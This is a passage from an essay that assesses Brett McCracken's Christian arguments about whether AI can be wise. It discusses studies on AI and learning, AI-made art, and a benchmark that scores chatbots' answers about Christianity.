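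This clears him of hypocrisy, but he raised a harder problem in the same Subsplash interview. He worried that a video about Jesus becomes trivial when it appears among dance videos on TikTok, and he argued for keeping Christian content in a more sacred space. An article from The Gospel Coalition can also appear in a feed among unrelated posts, and McCracken acknowledged that his argument sounded "a little paradoxical" coming from someone who produces content for the internet.

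## What McCracken says about generative AI

*The Wisdom Pyramid* came out almost two years before ChatGPT and barely mentions AI. In the introduction, McCracken complains about "the creepy artificial intelligence that now finishes your sentences" in email. He lists it with Netflix recommendations and Google searches as part of an internet built around each user. This belongs to his complaint about an information diet of only what tastes good, and he wasn't yet worried about people asking AI how to live.

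He took up that worry in *From Data to Discernment*, an article for Logos, which sells Bible-study software. The article is undated, but McCracken treats ChatGPT as a novelty in it, so he probably wrote it in 2023 or 2024. In 2026 he discussed the same subject with Christopher Watkin, a Monash University academic who hosts The Gospel Coalition's podcast *Silicon Spiritualities*. Watkin asked some hard questions, though he is a friendly interviewer. Both men contributed to Hansen and Flowers' *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), a collection of Christian essays on AI.

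McCracken has also published two books since ChatGPT appeared. He and Ivan Mesa edited *Scrolling Ourselves to Death* (2025), a collection inspired by Neil Postman. A year later he told Watkin that someone needed to write *Prompting Ourselves to Death*. In *The Wisdom of Sleep* (2026) he argues that sleep makes people wiser by reminding them of their limits, which also matter in his case against wise machines. "We are not God. We can't stay awake," he told Ken Berding in *The Gift of Sleep*. A review for The Gospel Coalition quotes him urging Christians to reject "digital life's illusion of disembodied limitlessness".

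### Why he thinks AI can't be wise

McCracken defines wisdom as rightly ordered love and reverence toward God. He thinks love and reverence are emotions that only a creature with a body can have. He also cites Job and Psalm 90 to argue that people become wise partly through suffering and through knowing they will die. A chatbot has no body, doesn't suffer and won't die, so it can't be wise, however much information it supplies. In the Logos article he also argues more directly that only humans can have wisdom, because they bear the image of God.

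McCracken's argument doesn't depend on how capable AI is. He expects AI to surpass people in knowledge, if it hasn't already, and he told Watkin that its answers will look more and more like wisdom. No test result could refute or support his argument. It also doesn't help someone who thinks of wisdom as good judgment about how to live and wants to know how good a chatbot's advice is.

McCracken's claim that wisdom requires a body is hard to reconcile with his own Christian beliefs. Christians traditionally believe that God has no body except in Jesus, and that angels are spirits who worship him. In 2 Samuel, a woman tells King David that he has wisdom like an angel's. If these beliefs are right, neither a body nor the image of God can be necessary for wisdom in general. McCracken could drop both requirements and keep the simpler claim that chatbots don't love or worship God, which is enough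 for his argument.

Watkin raised a sceptic's objection that engineers could build an AI that suffers, and answered it himself by distinguishing between imitating suffering and taking part in it. McCracken had already made a similar point about actors, who can portray emotions convincingly without having them. The distinction is sound, but it isn't a way to test whether a particular machine is suffering or only imitating it, and Watkin thinks the two could become impossible to tell apart. McCracken said he would "plant my flag" on the claim that AI can never feel. That is a view about what minds are, and it's hard to see what evidence would change it.

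### Has AI created new knowledge?

McCracken also wrote in the Logos article that AI "does not create new knowledge", which is now wrong. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. One of its Claude models had found the core of the algorithm without human input. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Many computer scientists had assumed that any general method for solving it would need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but the new algorithm is faster than that. An OpenAI model refuted the same assumption that month, and the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Neither model could have found its result by summarising what people already knew.

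This example doesn't contradict McCracken's companion claim that AI doesn't originate questions, because people had been asking about 3-SAT for decades. But he has weakened a related argument. Watkin asked what he would tell Sarah, an imaginary seventeen-year-old who wants to be an illustrator and has discovered that AI already draws better than she does. McCracken suggested that AI will always depend on original human work, so artists like Sarah might become more valuable. He then added that human originality is also a matter of "remixing" what an artist has taken in, and asked, "So is it really all that different?" If he is right about remixing, recombining old material doesn't distinguish machines from people.

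McCracken also quotes ChatGPT in support of his view. When he asked it whether AI can be wise, it answered that AI "cannot truly be considered wise in the same way that a human can be". This is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots in how to describe themselves, and the model could have learned the answer from the many things people had written about the limits of machines. The answer also described qualities such as empathy and moral judgment as "not yet" within reach, whereas McCracken says they never will be, and it didn't mention God.

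Keith Plummer, a dean at Cairn University, is more sceptical. He told Sarah Eekhoff Zylstra, who hosts another Gospel Coalition podcast, that when ChatGPT apologises for a mistake, "There's no regret there whatsoever." The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's expressions of modesty.

### Friction worth keeping

McCracken approves of using AI for dull work. He suggests having it check terms and conditions, summarise a ninety-page legal document, or help a sound engineer mix a song. In the Logos article, he recommends it to pastors and seminary students as a "digital research assistant" that can parse biblical languages and trace a theme through Scripture, provided they don't hand such work over completely.

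McCracken doesn't want pastors to use generative AI to write their sermons, or Christians to use it to avoid reading the Bible. On the day he spoke to Watkin, he had three chapters of Numbers to read, "not the most stimulating reading", and ChatGPT could have given him the main points in thirty seconds. He thinks people should take questions about a romantic relationship to God or their pastor rather than to AI. He also thinks artists should come up with their own ideas and use AI only to help carry them out.

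McCracken accepts some uses of AI and resists others mostly because of how the effort affects the person making it. He says that what matters is "how the friction forms you" and that friction isn't good in itself. The kind he wants to keep could be called formative friction. A pastor who struggles with a difficult passage absorbs it and has to think about how to live by it. He misses this if he reads out a sermon that AI wrote, even if the congregation hears the same words.

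This test is useful but hard to apply to whole categories of work. McCracken treats parsing biblical languages as laborious work that AI can help with, yet a first-year student who lets software do it won't learn much Greek. He also worries that artists who use AI in small ways will go on to use it in bigger ones.

Watkin asked whether Christians might have made the same complaint about the printing press, which spared people the labour of copying books by hand. McCracken thought the comparison was a good one and said that copying had probably formed the copyists spiritually, so its decline was a real loss. But he said printing also brought a new and valuable difficulty, because more people now had to sit alone with a Bible and make sense of it. So an invention can destroy some formative friction and still be worth having. AI might also bring new kinds of useful effort, such as learning to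 check a fluent answer, and nothing in McCracken's reply rules this out.

Watkin recalled a comparison by John Dyer, the theologian who reviewed *The Wisdom Pyramid*. For most of history people struggled to get enough calories, and now many struggle not to eat too many. Similarly, people have always tried to make life easier and must now decide how much difficulty to keep. The comparison suits McCracken, who thinks in terms of diets, but he doesn't say how much difficulty is enough.

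McCracken is firmer that people should protect boredom, solitude and unplanned encounters. He likes to sit on a park bench without his phone and daydream, and says that some of his articles and books began that way. He adds that God doesn't seem to value efficiency much, having made people who sleep for a third of their lives and "thousands of species of hummingbirds" (there are about 360).

### Will people forget how to think?

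McCracken compares thinking to a muscle that wastes away without use. He fears a time when "no one's left" who can step back and assess things deeply. He also cites Nicholas Carr's argument in *The Shallows* that the internet has already changed people's brains.

Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT tested something close to this in *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). They asked 54 people from Boston-area universities to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 people in that group couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. This fits what McCracken says about sermons, since people seem to take in less of what they haven't composed.

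Lower connectivity may only mean that the task was easier, so it isn't evidence that anyone's ability to think had wasted away. A better test is how people perform once they lose the help. The researchers tried this in a fourth session, where ChatGPT users wrote unaided and unaided writers used ChatGPT. Only 18 people came back for it, nine from each group, which is too few to settle much.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a much larger experiment, with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot did far better on practice maths problems, but when they lost access to it they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had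 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those without it. The AI users who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code.

These experiments support McCracken's distinction between helpful and harmful ways of removing effort. But they measure how well people learn something new over short periods, while he fears that a whole society will lose abilities people already have. Teachers may be able to limit that loss by raising their standards. Christianity Today notes that they made exams harder when calculators arrived, but have often kept the same standards since AI became widely available.

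### If AI had written *Hamlet*

Watkin asked McCracken to imagine waking up to the news that AI had written *Hamlet*, with every word the same. McCracken said it would make "a world of difference" to him. As a film critic he has always paid close attention to the people behind a work, which he sees as a way of loving his neighbour. He gave a real example, Holy Groove, a popular source of AI-made Christian music on Spotify. He finds the songs beautiful and easy to listen to, but lost interest as soon as he learned how they were made.

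McCracken reacts this way because he wants someone to thank. Formative friction doesn't explain it, since listening to a song takes the same effort whoever made it. Watkin suggested that AI art might have too much soul, because it draws on so many people at once. McCracken admitted that a film also has hundreds of people behind it, but said he can usually name one or two of them. Nobody knows who wrote Job, though, so he must only need somebody to have made the work, whether or not he knows the name.

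McCracken is entitled to care about that, and many people who don't share his religion would feel the same. But that doesn't mean the work teaches any less. If *Hamlet* helped a grieving reader, she wouldn't lose what she had understood because of a later headline.

His advice to Sarah has a similar limit. He told her that art is mostly about the process, including who she becomes by making it, and that it expresses what she loves. Those are good reasons to keep drawing, but she had also asked why she should study art in college, and the answer partly depends on whether anyone will pay her to draw.

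### Where would a chatbot go in the pyramid?

McCracken doesn't place chatbots in the pyramid in either the Logos article or the interview. He argues that AI can't be wise, but this doesn't determine what place chatbots should have, because the pyramid ranks sources, and a source needn't be wise itself. For example, a river doesn't fear God, but the pyramid includes nature in its third layer.

The obvious place for chatbots is at the tip of the pyramid, with the internet and social media, though they don't fit neatly into any layer. McCracken's reasons for his ranking mostly support putting them there, and his rules about going online for a purpose and leaving afterwards would be sensible for chatbots too. But if someone asks a chatbot why God allows suffering, the answer might combine the book of Job, Augustine and an argument on Reddit in a few smooth paragraphs. McCracken tells people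 to trust some kinds of source more than others, and this reader often can't tell which kind she is reading, as she could if she were reading Augustine himself on her phone.

A chatbot also affects McCracken's three bad habits differently. The mother whose baby won't sleep could get one answer instead of six conflicting articles, which would relieve the problem of too much information. But she would get it in seconds, which would worsen the problem of speed, and the chatbot would fit the answer to what she had told it about herself.

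The tailoring matters even more when people want comfort. In a 2026 talk for The Gospel Coalition, Hansen cited a *Harvard Business Review* ranking that put therapy and companionship first among uses of AI in both 2025 and 2026. He warned that people were confiding in software designed never to tell them what they don't want to hear.

### Marking chatbots on the Nicene Creed

McCracken's employer has tested chatbots in a different way. In *AI Christian Benchmark*, Michael Graham (2025) asked seven AI platforms seven questions that people often ask Google about Christianity, including "Who is Jesus?" and "Is the Bible reliable?" He used the free versions and gave them no background about the user. Seven Christian scholars marked the answers out of 100. A score of 65 meant an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, the fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score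 of 80 meant it reflected the emphases of The Gospel Coalition and historic Protestant creeds.

| Platform | Overall score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 64 |
| Perplexity | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 |
| GPT-4o | 59 |
| Grok 4 | 52 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 50 |
| Llama 3.7 | 40 |

None of the models reached 65 overall. Graham told Zylstra that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, came first "by far", but it was level with Perplexity in his published scores. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well answer differently.

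Graham blames the differences mainly on the companies' alignment teams, the staff who shape how a model behaves, because he thinks the technology and training data are nearly identical. The Gospel Coalition treats repeated opening sentences as a sign of human interference. Neither point is convincing. Companies train their models differently, and a model that has learned to favour one opening will often repeat it when people ask the same question. Slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Christian Benchmark* (2026) list model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, among the explanations, which weakens the idea that the models were nearly identical.

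The benchmark scores an answer on what it says about Christianity, whereas McCracken's pyramid ranks the kind of source it comes from. By McCracken's account, a chatbot that scored 100 would still lack wisdom, and a reader who relied on it instead of the Bible would still have her pyramid upside down. The two approaches are most similar on Grok, which Graham found citing X, Reddit and Wikipedia most often. He told Zylstra that its answers seemed to mirror the "information diet" he imagines Elon Musk has.

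Graham also worries about a change that affects McCracken's advice. People who searched Google had to judge which links to trust, but a chatbot gives them an answer with that choice already made. Graham recommends going to the Bible and books first where possible, much as McCracken would. If people do ask a chatbot, he wants them to name their church tradition and ask for an answer consistent with it. He says every platform can score 100 with such instructions. A Presbyterian who does this will probably get better Presbyterian answers, but she will also be asking for information that suits her own taste, and will be less likely to come across anything that corrects her.
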